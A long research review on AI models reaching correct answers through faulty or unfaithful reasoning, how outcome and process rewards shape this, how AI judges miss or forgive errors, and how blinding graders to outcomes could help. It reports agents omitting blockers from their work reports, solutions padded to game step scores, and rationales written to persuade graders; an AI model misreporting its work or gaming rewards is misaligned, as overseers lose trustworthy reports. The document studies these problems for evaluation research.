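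These figures also show how often unsound work succeeds, which the audits of software patches could not. All 58 sound solutions reached the right answer, so 59 of the 88 unsound ones (67%) did too. A right answer raised the chance that the reasoning was sound only from 40% to 50%.

The standard was strict, since one step that didn't follow made a solution unsound. The annotators had the official solutions and the results of an automatic answer check. If knowing that an answer was right affected them, it probably made them more lenient, so it is unlikely to explain the high rate of faults.

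Other estimates are lower. Ye and colleagues had the AI model Claude audit 2,000 solutions by a smaller model, and it found flaws in 26.28% of those with right answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested stronger models on 32 questions that a small model had only ever got right by faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The test used 2025 models and questions chosen to elicit faulty reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence about newer models on ordinary problems.

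### Six kinds of fault

Mang and colleagues also had four people examine the small model's solutions. They sorted the faults into six kinds, and the fraction 16/64 is one of their examples.

| Fault | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition that a step needs | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for every n |
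| "Miracle step" | 21 | After some confused steps, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value |

Some of these errors are much worse than others. One extra line covering the case x = 0 can fix a division by x, but a miracle step can't be fixed this way because it reaches the answer without an argument.

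To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other faults. They suspect that the model had often memorised the answer from its training data and jumped to it when the derivation failed. If so, the written solution is both invalid and unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation, and 64 guesses could easily include the correct answer for other reasons.

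### Why rewarding answers doesn't remove the fault

Developers often train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. So a solution that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes gets the same reward as one that divides the top and bottom by 16, and training reinforces both equally.

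The same reward discourages good steps in failed attempts. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions step by step. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but were rewarded anyway, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct but were penalized.

Outcome rewards can still improve reasoning indirectly, because sound reasoning succeeds more often. Ye and colleagues express this with a simple formula. Let α be the chance that the model reasons soundly and ε the chance that unsound reasoning still gets the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds, then:

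average reward = α + ε(1 − α) = (1 − ε)α + ε

When ε is zero, a 10-point rise in α raises the average reward by 10 points. When ε is 67%, as in Guo and colleagues' data, the same rise adds only 3.3 points. The model can also increase its reward by getting better at guessing or remembering answers, which raises ε.

In practice, training with outcome rewards alone can still improve reasoning. After Ye and colleagues trained a model this way, Claude found flawed reasoning behind 8% of its right answers, compared with 26% for the untrained model. The two audits covered different sets of solutions, so the real drop may be smaller, but outcome rewards clearly don't have to make reasoning worse.

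### Rewarding the steps as well

A process reward depends on the reasoning, usually through a second model that scores each step. Ye and colleagues compared the obvious way to use these scores, adding them to the outcome reward, with a filter that uses them only to decide which right answers to train on. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems.

| Model trained | Outcome reward only | Step scores added to the reward | Step scores used as a filter |
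|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

Adding the step scores made all three models less accurate. Solutions grew longer and more repetitive, apparently because padding them with easy steps raised the average score. The filter avoided this because the model gained nothing directly from a higher step score. A variant of the filter cut the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 8% to 6% in Claude's audit, but that change is too small to show much.

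Models that score each step of a solution also often give high scores to steps that look right but are wrong, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). The paper attributes this partly to the models' training data, in which even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the first serious error.

Mixing outcome and process rewards sometimes works. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared the two rewards and their mixture on a very small model. The model's solutions often contradicted themselves with process rewards alone, and contained more arithmetic and derivation errors with outcome rewards alone. Mixed rewards produced the fewest catastrophic errors.

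Mang and colleagues tried a more specific kind of process reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution must establish, such as that a divisor isn't zero. A smaller model scored each solution from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and this score replaced the outcome reward.

They tested the trained models on problems from a US competition, counting a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts succeeded. The model trained on outcomes solved 57.9% of the problems when judged by answers alone, and 26.7% when the reasoning also had to be sound. It therefore never produced a sound solution for more than half of the problems it had "solved". Training on rubrics raised the two figures to 83.9% and 62.6%.

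Across the test problems, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and ignored conditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers think the increase happened because the model now wrote out more of its working, which left more room for small slips.

Of the right answers that received full marks under the rubrics, 17.6% still had faulty reasoning. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the smaller model and judged the final solutions, so the trained model may have learned to produce solutions that Gemini rates highly. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found no sign of bias towards the rubric-trained model. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from the rubrics and how much from training on scores from such a capable model.

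### AI judges and human graders

To test whether graders notice faulty reasoning behind a right answer, researchers need examples in which the answer stays right. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) has a model plant errors in mathematical solutions but requires each error to change the final answer, so a grader could catch the errors by checking the answer alone.

Marked exams and proofs are more useful, because experts have scored the reasoning. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges 224 answers by high-school students, with a reference solution and a rubric for each problem. A second human grader marked 50 of the answers without seeing the first expert's scores.

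| Grader | Same score as the expert | Two or more points away |
|---|---|---|
| Second human | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

The judges did better on solutions written by AI models, where Gemini's grades were off by two or more points only 12.8% of the time. The figures for students' work may therefore overstate how badly AI judges grade other models' solutions.

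In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, a student correctly found the area of a triangle but left out much of the required argument, including why the triangle was the only one possible. The expert gave 9 of 14 points, and Gemini gave all 14. Gemini flagged the missing algebra for the side lengths but wrote that the student's mention of the law of cosines "implies this step was performed". The missing algebra does work out, so this was a reasonable guess about what the student knew, but Gemini gave credit for work the student hadn't shown.

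### Missing an error and forgiving it

A judge can give a flawed solution a high score because it missed the error, or because it detected the error but gave it little weight. Another student in Mao and colleagues' study replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and then worked with the wrong function. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but still gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Gemini also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the interval in question.

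Forgiving an error can be reasonable. Teachers sometimes give credit for correct work that follows from an early slip, and Gemini's output described its grading this way. The expert treated the slip as invalidating everything that depended on it. They disagreed about how many points to deduct for the error, so telling Gemini to check more carefully would not have settled it. When Mao and colleagues added a separate verification phase for all the answers, the share of scores that were off by two or more points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

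Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found clearer cases in which an AI judge missed errors. Experts scored 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7, and the researchers compared the experts' scores with those of AI judges. One judge, OpenAI's o3, called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. When given a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3 found that a central inequality in the proof was false for some values and gave it 1 point. The researchers examined the 20 proofs whose o3 scores differed most with and without this help, and found that in 80% of them a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental error.

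Without help, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average and came within one point of the experts 49.5% of the time. With both aids, it no longer scored too high on average, and it came within one point 76.5% of the time. Two experts scoring the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors o3, because the experts used the same marking schemes and could also consult an AI's assessment.

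Ma and colleagues' best judge, which combined five runs of o3 with both aids, still scored some proofs too high and others too low. It gave credit to an elaborate argument by Gemini 2.5 Pro that depended on certain paths not crossing but never established that they don't. In another proof, it treated a false claim as one that only needed more justification. It also marked down a correct proof because the solver had first tried and abandoned a wrong approach. Overall, it scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low, so it was not lenient in general.

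A judge may accept flawed work because it misses the errors or because it notices them but penalizes them too lightly. Accept-or-reject verdicts can't distinguish these two causes, but scores can help. If the judge penalizes errors too lightly, flawed solutions still score below sound ones, and a higher pass mark will reject them. If it misses the errors, flawed and sound solutions get the same scores, so no pass mark can separate them.

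In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found the first pattern when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded olympiad proofs in a single pass. The model gave too much credit to proofs that humans scored from 0 to 4, but still separated them fairly well from proofs that deserved 5 or more. Its exact scores were poor. On one of the two collections of proofs, only 32% of its scores were within one point of the human score, whereas giving every proof the most common score would have put 56% within one point. A developer could use this judge to reject bad proofs but not to decide which failed proof was closest to being correct.

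The remedies differ too. A reference solution helps the judge notice errors by giving it something to compare a suspicious step with. A marking scheme can also set the penalty for an error in advance. One of Ma and colleagues' schemes allowed at most 5 points out of 7 if the proof of a key lemma was flawed, however good the rest was.

None of these studies shows that the right answer caused the leniency. Solutions with right answers also tend to contain more good work, which deserves credit. A better test would show graders the same invalid step leading to a right answer and to a wrong one, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 and in 16/65 to get 1/5. If graders objected to the step less often in 16/64, the correct answer would be the likely reason. The experimenter would have to ask about the step itself, since graders could reject 1/5 without noticing how the solver got it.

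### Obstacles missing from a report

People who use AI agents often judge the work by the agent's own report. Suppose an agent has to total the sales in three files but can't find one of them. It could total the other two and report that the task is finished. Every sentence about what it did might be true, but the reader would think the total covered all three files. If the missing file recorded no sales, the total would still be right.

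OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports a problem of this kind. In two tests, the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception", though an agent can leave out an obstacle without intending to deceive.

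Omissions are hard to catch by reading. People in Park and colleagues' study failed to report most missing steps, even when they were looking for errors. Omissions in an agent's report may be even harder to catch, because a reader who doesn't know what problems the agent had can't tell what it left out. The agent's record of its actions would show the failed attempt to open the file, but a reader who is happy with the result has little reason to check the record.

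### When faulty reasoning is harmless

The reasoning behind an answer doesn't matter when someone can check the answer independently and needs it only once. If a model gives two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to confirm that they are right, even if the model guessed. Requiring sound reasoning in such cases would mean rejecting useful answers and adding checks that change nothing. Many of the faults that Guo's and Mang's annotators recorded were also gaps that a competent reader could fill.

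This defence depends on knowing that the answer is right. Researchers could tell that 80.1% of answers were correct because they had the official answers. Someone who asks a model a new question usually has no official answer to check against, and may be relying on the reasoning as evidence. In that case, a fault in the reasoning weakens the support for the answer, even if the answer is correct.

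A correct answer also isn't enough when someone will reuse the method. Knowing that two weighings are enough to find a counterfeit coin doesn't tell you how to find it, and a pupil who learns to simplify 16/64 by cancelling the sixes will get nearly every other fraction wrong. Code can likewise pass its tests for a reason that won't hold for later inputs. People want a proof for its reasoning, so a true conclusion doesn't excuse an invalid step. Computer-checked proofs avoid this risk because software verifies every step.

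Developers reuse methods on a large scale when they train new models on old models' solutions. If they keep every solution with a right answer, those with faulty reasoning become examples to imitate. Guo and colleagues report flaws in a large share of the solutions they sampled from one public training set, but their figures conflict. They write that 57.7% were flawed, while their table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers to problems from that set that had *sound* reasoning, which would leave 42.3% flawed.

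People use right answers to predict how a model will do on new problems, but an answer recalled from training is poor evidence of that. In Ma and colleagues' data, expert scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs averaged 2.73 out of 7 on problems published before the end of its training data and 1.72 on later ones. Scores for the other two models fell by about 0.4 points. Memorisation may explain part of the drop, but the later problems also came from a different mix of competitions. Gemini's later problems included none from the Putnam, the competition on which the models had scored best.

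## Hiding the result from whoever judges the reasoning

In outcome blinding, graders judge the reasoning before they learn whether the answer is right, so a correct answer can't make them more lenient. Physicists, journals and forensic laboratories already use versions of this method, and evaluators can apply it to an AI's rationale.

### Physicists who hide their own answers

In the early 1930s, the physicist Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The formula included an angle in his apparatus that he knew was roughly 340°. *Blind Analyses*, a set of UBC lecture slides, describes how he finished his analysis with this rough figure and only then measured the angle exactly, so he couldn't know his answer until the end. He wrote that it was easy "to unconsciously work toward a certain value", for instance by looking for corrections that move the result in the desired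 direction.

If physicists search for mistakes when a result looks wrong and stop when it looks right, they correct the errors that push it away from the expected value but keep the ones that push it closer.

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, used a more elaborate version of this method when measuring how muons, heavier relatives of the electron, behave in a magnetic field. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the result to within 127 parts per billion. The physicists had reason to care about the answer because an earlier experiment's result had differed from theory by about 3.5 standard deviations, a possible sign of unknown particles.

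The measurement depends on timing how fast the muons' spins turn. Before each run, the experimenters set the clock behind the detectors to a frequency that was off by a secret amount, in a range of about 25 parts per million, roughly 200 times the final uncertainty. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the true frequency.

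Each analysis group also hid its result from the others. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that a group typed in a phrase, which a program converted into another offset without displaying it. When the groups had finished their analyses, including all cross-checks, they switched to a shared offset. This let them check whether their results agreed without revealing the true value. They removed the shared offset and learned the clock's true frequency only after deciding to publish.

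The collaboration then has to accept the answer. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) states that an analysis is not fully blind if anyone changes a step after seeing the result. At the STAR experiment, which studies collisions between atomic nuclei, reviewers confirm afterwards that the frozen code produced the published results, according to *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019).

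Physicists can also test whether the blinding itself damaged the data. *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI* (2019) describes a neutron experiment whose organisers kept an unaltered copy of the data hidden. After the reveal, the results from the altered and unaltered data differed by the offset added for blinding, as they should.

### The case for wider use

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, argued that other sciences should adopt blind analysis. In a passage that Christensen quotes on a research-transparency blog, they suggest that a program alter the data's values or labels while the researchers choose and debug their methods. Before seeing the unaltered data, the researchers agree to publish whatever they find. They can run more analyses afterward but should label them "post-blind".

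Some advocates of blind analysis prefer it to preregistration, in which researchers write down their plan before the analysis. Researchers can't anticipate every decision or programming bug, so they end up making some choices after seeing how those choices affect the results. Blind analysts can keep correcting their work until the results are revealed. At BaBar, a particle physics experiment, colleagues reviewed analyses and asked for changes while the results were still hidden. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* reports that the collaboration had reservations at first but later made the method standard.

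MacCoun and Perlmutter acknowledge that it can be hard to hide a result without also hiding what the analyst needs to see. *Muon g-2* (2024), for example, describes a blinding scheme for theoretical calculations in which analysts can't fully see the effect of a change or a new dataset until the reveal. MacCoun and Perlmutter also say that researchers should test how well blinding works instead of assuming that it does.

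Biologists have compared experiments in which the people recording data knew which samples they were looking at with experiments in which they didn't. Those who knew reported effects 27% stronger on average, according to *Scientists don't turn a blind eye to bias* (2015). The comparison doesn't prove that blinding made the difference, because careful researchers may both blind their experiments and run them better in other ways. The comparison is also about recording data, which comes before the analysis.

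### Reviewing a study before it has results

Emerson's trial suggests that journals should hide the result from referees, which they can do by having the study reviewed before anyone runs it. In a registered report, the researchers submit their introduction and methods, and the referees can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study however it turns out. In a second review, the referees check whether the researchers followed the plan.

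In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. They think it plausible that registered reports lowered the rate by reducing selective publication, false positives or both. But researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of. The comparison also can't separate the format's effect on referees from its effect on authors, who no longer need a positive result to get published.

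Preregistration alone may not have the same effect. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered and did not find a lower proportion of positive results among the preregistered ones. Editors and referees still see the results of an ordinary preregistered paper, so this finding fits the idea that hiding results from them matters. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two comparisons used different papers.

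In results-free review, reviewers assess a finished study with its results removed. Silberzahn and Uhlmann describe a project in *Nature* that worked this way. They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' answers ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a strong effect. Before revealing these answers, the organisers circulated anonymous descriptions of the methods. The researchers rated each other's approaches, and the teams could then improve their analyses.

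This let the researchers criticise a method without knowing whether they would like its answer. But no group rated the methods with the results visible, so the project can't show how much hiding the results changed the ratings. Each team also knew its own result, so only the judging of other teams' methods was blind.

### Revealing evidence in order

To decide whether a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, a forensic examiner has to see both. But an examiner who sees the suspect's profile first may treat a faint signal in the sample as real because it fits the profile. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA evidence, proposed that examiners interpret the sample and write down their interpretation before seeing the suspect's profile.

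Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, developed this into Linear Sequential Unmasking, which also applies to other kinds of forensic comparison. Examiners can still revise their first reading after they see the withheld information, but the revisions are limited and must be recorded.

A later version helps laboratories decide what to reveal and when. It ranks information by how objective and relevant it is and how strongly it could bias the examiner. A confession, for example, could easily bias a fingerprint examiner but has no bearing on whether two prints look alike. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, offers a worksheet for using the method in real cases.

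CSAFE cites research showing that biasing information affects examiners' decisions and that the order of information matters. This research supports the reasoning behind the method, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes a laboratory avoids by adopting it.

### A version for AI rationales

An evaluator of AI systems could borrow from all three fields:

1. Freeze the rationale by saving a copy before anyone knows the result. Remove the final answer and any claims about how the work turned out, such as "all tests pass".
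2. Have someone grade the reasoning without the outcome, using criteria written in advance.
3. Record the score and the reasons for it where the grader can't alter them.
4. Reveal the outcome.
5. Let the grader revise the score, but log the size of every revision and the reason for it, and keep the original.

The log can then show how much the outcome influenced the grader. Suppose a grader scores 100 rationales from 0 to 10, and 60 of the answers turn out right and 40 wrong. The numbers are invented, and every score revision is two points to keep the arithmetic simple.

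| | 60 right answers | 40 wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before the reveal | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Scores raised by two points | 18 | 2 | |
| Scores lowered by two points | 3 | 18 | |
| Average score after the reveal | 7.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The original gap of 1.0 can't be outcome bias, because the grader didn't know the outcomes. It may mean that better reasoning succeeds more often. Revealing the outcomes widened the gap by 1.3 points.

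Some of those 1.3 points may be justified, since learning that an answer is wrong can help a grader find the faulty step. So a second grader, who doesn't know the outcomes, checks the reason given for each revision. Suppose this grader confirms eight of the reductions after wrong answers and three of the increases after right ones. Without those 11 revisions, the averages after the reveal would be 6.9 and 5.1, so 0.8 points of the widening would still have no confirmed reason. With only 100 items, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 1.2.

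Even the 0.8 isn't necessarily a mistake, because success is some evidence of sound reasoning, as in the Bayesian example. To separate this inference from bias, the instructions should ask evaluators to score the reasoning as written, not to estimate how likely it is to be sound.

The confirmed revisions can also hide uneven checking. If the grader reopened 30 of the 40 rationales with wrong answers but only 12 of the 60 with right ones, any faults in the other 48 would have gone unnoticed. The log should therefore record which rationales the grader reopened as well as which scores changed.

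### Why graders need real ignorance

Hiding the outcome from graders is harder than asking them to ignore it, but people in Fischhoff's experiments couldn't reliably ignore an outcome they had been shown. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found a similar problem in two AI models that made decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor compared each decision with the one the same model made when the description left out race and gender.

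Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender moved its answers further from those it gave without knowing them, raising the average distance from 3.85 to 4.64 on a log-odds scale. Asking how it would have decided without knowing them raised the distance to 9.24. The instructions partly reduced the models' systematic preference for some groups but distorted individual decisions. Christian and Mazor recommend letting a model consult a fresh copy of itself that never receives the information. They didn't study outcomes, but *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research in which models' judgments of clinical cases shifted with the outcome, much like hindsight bias in people.

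A small revision in the log doesn't prove that the outcome had little influence, because a grader who has already committed to a score may be reluctant to change it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier score can pull an AI judge's next score towards it, and that neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning helped in the case tested. Fresh copies of the judge also avoid this problem, since a developer can give the outcome to one copy, withhold it from another, and compare their scores.

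### What trials exist

There seems to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 in which people graded the same AI reasoning both with and without seeing the outcome. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) hid the outcome in *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark*, where GPT-5.4 graded how models reasoned about receipts, forms and other images containing text. They removed the line with the model's final answer and withheld the correct one. GPT-5.4's scores closely matched those of three PhD students who graded under the same conditions, but nobody graded with the outcome visible. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), by contrast, the AI judge is given the correct answer while it grades the reasoning.

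*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct trial. It collected 1,255 attempts by AI agents to write a test that would expose a known bug. AI judges read the record of each attempt and scored the quality of the work. In one condition, the judges also learned the result of running the test on the faulty program. A useful test should fail on that program because the bug is present.

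The agents and judges never saw the stricter standard that the researchers used to decide which tests were good. A good test also had to pass once the bug was fixed and keep failing after an unrelated change to the program. Only 208 of the attempts met this standard.

The researchers then calculated how often a good test received a higher score than a bad one, where guessing would give 50%. The main judge scored the good test higher 72.8% of the time with the visible result hidden and 83.1% of the time with it shown. The improvement isn't surprising, because all the good tests were among the 722 that ran and failed on the faulty program, so the result ruled out the other 533 attempts.

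Yan and colleagues call the increase "inflation" because a developer could mistake it for a better understanding of the agent's work. The trial doesn't measure outcome bias, though, since the judge saw each attempt only with its real result.

A false report gives a clearer test, because it carries no information about the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but one had received a false warning, supposedly from an expert screening. That judge scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99. This is only one example, and the report was of a failure rather than a success, but it shows that a judge can check the work and still defer to what it was told.

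### Keeping two scores

Yan and colleagues' results also show how to use an outcome as evidence without showing it to the judge. When they combined the main judge's blind score with the visible result afterwards, the figure was 82.0%, only 1.1 percentage points below the 83.1% for the judge that saw the result. The developer could also still tell how much the score and the result each contributed.

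The blind score was most useful among attempts with the same visible result. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed as intended, 42.0% of those with higher blind scores were good, compared with 17.2% of those with lower scores. But the researchers could not reliably detect any benefit from four smaller judges beyond the visible result and the cost of each attempt. Simple counts, such as how often the agent had run its tests, also provided most of the benefit of the main judge.

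Separate scores also prevent an evaluator from counting the outcome twice. Suppose the odds that a rationale is sound start at 1 to 1, a success multiplies them by 1.5, and a good blind score multiplies them by 2. The combined odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Now suppose the grader had seen the success and scored the rationale more generously, so the evaluator multiplied by 3 instead of 2. The odds would be 4.5 to 1, or 82%, with no new evidence.

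A grader of the result should likewise not see the reasoning. *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, found that identical answers received different scores when their reasoning traces differed. It recommends also grading the answers without the traces.

Grading an agent's steps cannot replace grading its final reply, or vice versa. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges on a simulated customer-service agent that sometimes issued refunds without checking whether the customer was eligible. The agent's final reply was the same either way, so a judge that saw only the reply flagged faulty runs no more often than clean ones. When told to check every step, the same model caught all the faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but it missed most of the false promises Mohammadi had added to the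 replies.

### When the rationale gives away the result

Deleting the last line of a mathematical solution hides very little, because anyone who follows the working can usually tell what the answer would be, and a capable grader can tell whether it is right. Tu and colleagues argue that judging a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than judging its answer. If so, the best graders of reasoning will also be the hardest to blind to the result. They may then commit what *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls "fallacy oversight", ignoring broken steps because the final result is correct.

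An evaluator can ask graders to guess the outcome after they have scored the reasoning. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. Above-chance guesses are harder to interpret, because sound reasoning succeeds more often and good graders will recognize it. Blinding works best when the result comes from outside the text, as with surgery or a hidden software test.

Reference solutions create a similar problem, because they can reveal whether an answer is right, but withholding them can make the grading less reliable. Li and colleagues gave their grader reference steps. Without them, the correlation between the grader's scores and the students' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.82. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of Thai bar exam essays, agreement among AI judges fell from 0.77 to 0.47 without the reference answer, where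 1 is perfect agreement.

Even with references, a blind grader can miss an error that the outcome would have pointed to. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model had to work out a hidden discount from the total savings on a receipt. It undercounted a coupon and got the discount wrong, but its reasoning received full marks. A grader who knew the answer was wrong would have had a reason to recheck the sums. This is another reason to let graders revise their blind scores after they learn the result.

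### Persuasive reasoning with no result attached

Hiding the result from judges doesn't stop a plausible rationale from persuading them. The judges in Cai and colleagues' study never learned the outcomes, but plausible explanations still made them more lenient. A model trained to get high scores from graders who can't see the result could learn to write rationales that score well whether or not they are sound.

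Yan and colleagues also replaced all the raw output from the agent's tools with placeholders, which left their main judge with only the agent's own account of its work. The judge's performance barely changed. They warn that such a judge may be relying on the agent's word, and hiding the outcome would not expose a false account.

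## Testing the explanation separately from the result

A well-written rationale can still persuade a grader who can't see the result, so an evaluator also needs a test that a false rationale will fail no matter how well it is written. Gao's test of the iterator in the JSON case is an example.

Gao was testing a claim about a software library. Models also explain their own behaviour, and an evaluator can test those explanations only by watching what the model does.

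### Predicting the model's next answer

Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and its explanation is that the applicant changed jobs too recently. If that is the real reason, the model should be more likely to approve the same application if it listed ten years in one job. Researchers use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs on altered inputs like this one.

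*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures in two phases how much a model's explanation helps a predictor anticipate the model's answers. The predictor, which can be a person or another model, sees the original input, the model's answer and a changed input, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then does this again with the model's explanation. The experimenter runs the model on the changed input and counts how often the predictions in each phase were right. The task is to predict what the model will say, even if that is wrong, so the instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) remind the predictor that the model makes mistakes.

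The phase without an explanation is needed because many answers are easy to predict anyway. Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 answers right without explanations and 76 with them, because 12 wrong predictions became right and six right ones became wrong. If the explanations were useless, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the gain would be weak evidence that they helped.

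Results so far conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested leading models in seven domains and found that their explanations helped predictors and that the models have some privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models didn't help any of five predictors. After extra training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific changes that would alter their behaviour, but were often wrong. This study looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, which may be harder to explain than ordinary answers.

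The test exposed those confident explanations, which readers might well have rated highly, but it has weaknesses. An explanation can help a weak predictor by teaching it the subject. If a model's explanation states a formula, the predictor can use the formula to solve the changed problem, even if the model never used it. The test also penalizes vague explanations too little, because they seldom lead anyone to a wrong prediction. And the result depends on who is predicting, which is a reason to use both people and AI judges, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does.

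### Changing the input to see what mattered

An experimenter can also check directly, without a predictor, whether the facts cited in an explanation affected the answer. Matton did this by changing one concept in a question at a time. However, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard ways of scoring such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

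In an invented example, a loan model scores an application from 0 to 1 using the applicant's income, savings and repayment record, all of which are good.

| Facts the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| Income, savings and record | 0.90 |
| Savings and record | 0.85 |
| Income and savings | 0.65 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Record only | 0.30 |

One explanation attributes a model's high score to income, and another attributes it to the repayment record. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the model receives only the cited fact, and a smaller fall is better. Income does better on this criterion, with a fall of 0.30 against 0.60 for the repayment record. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the cited fact is removed, and a larger fall is better. The repayment record does better here, with a fall of 0.25 against 0.05 for income.

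Both measurements are correct. Income contributes more on its own, but the model can produce a similar score without it when it has the other two facts. A third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each fact a numerical weight. It is the average squared difference between the change in score that the weights predict and the actual change. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three criteria can contradict each other.

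Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" can be defined in several ways, and that the explanation's purpose has to determine which definition applies. For example, US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs to be told which change would have altered the decision. A regulator might care more about whether one forbidden fact would be enough for a refusal. Evaluators should choose the criterion before they see any scores, or a developer could report whichever one favours its explanations. Shanklin and colleagues analysed explanations that select or weight facts, but a written rationale that cites "income" is ambiguous in the same way.

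Language models make these tests harder to interpret. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because a comma is missing. It may also refuse to answer when an edit makes the text look odd. Experimenters therefore need to know how often the answer changes when nothing relevant has changed. If it changes on 10% of repeated runs and on 12% of runs without the cited fact, the test gives little evidence that the fact mattered.

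Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that self-explanations can be faithful, because models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. Even so, this may be compatible with the evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. A model could have learned how it tends to answer without being able to observe why, much as people can predict their own habits without knowing how they formed them.

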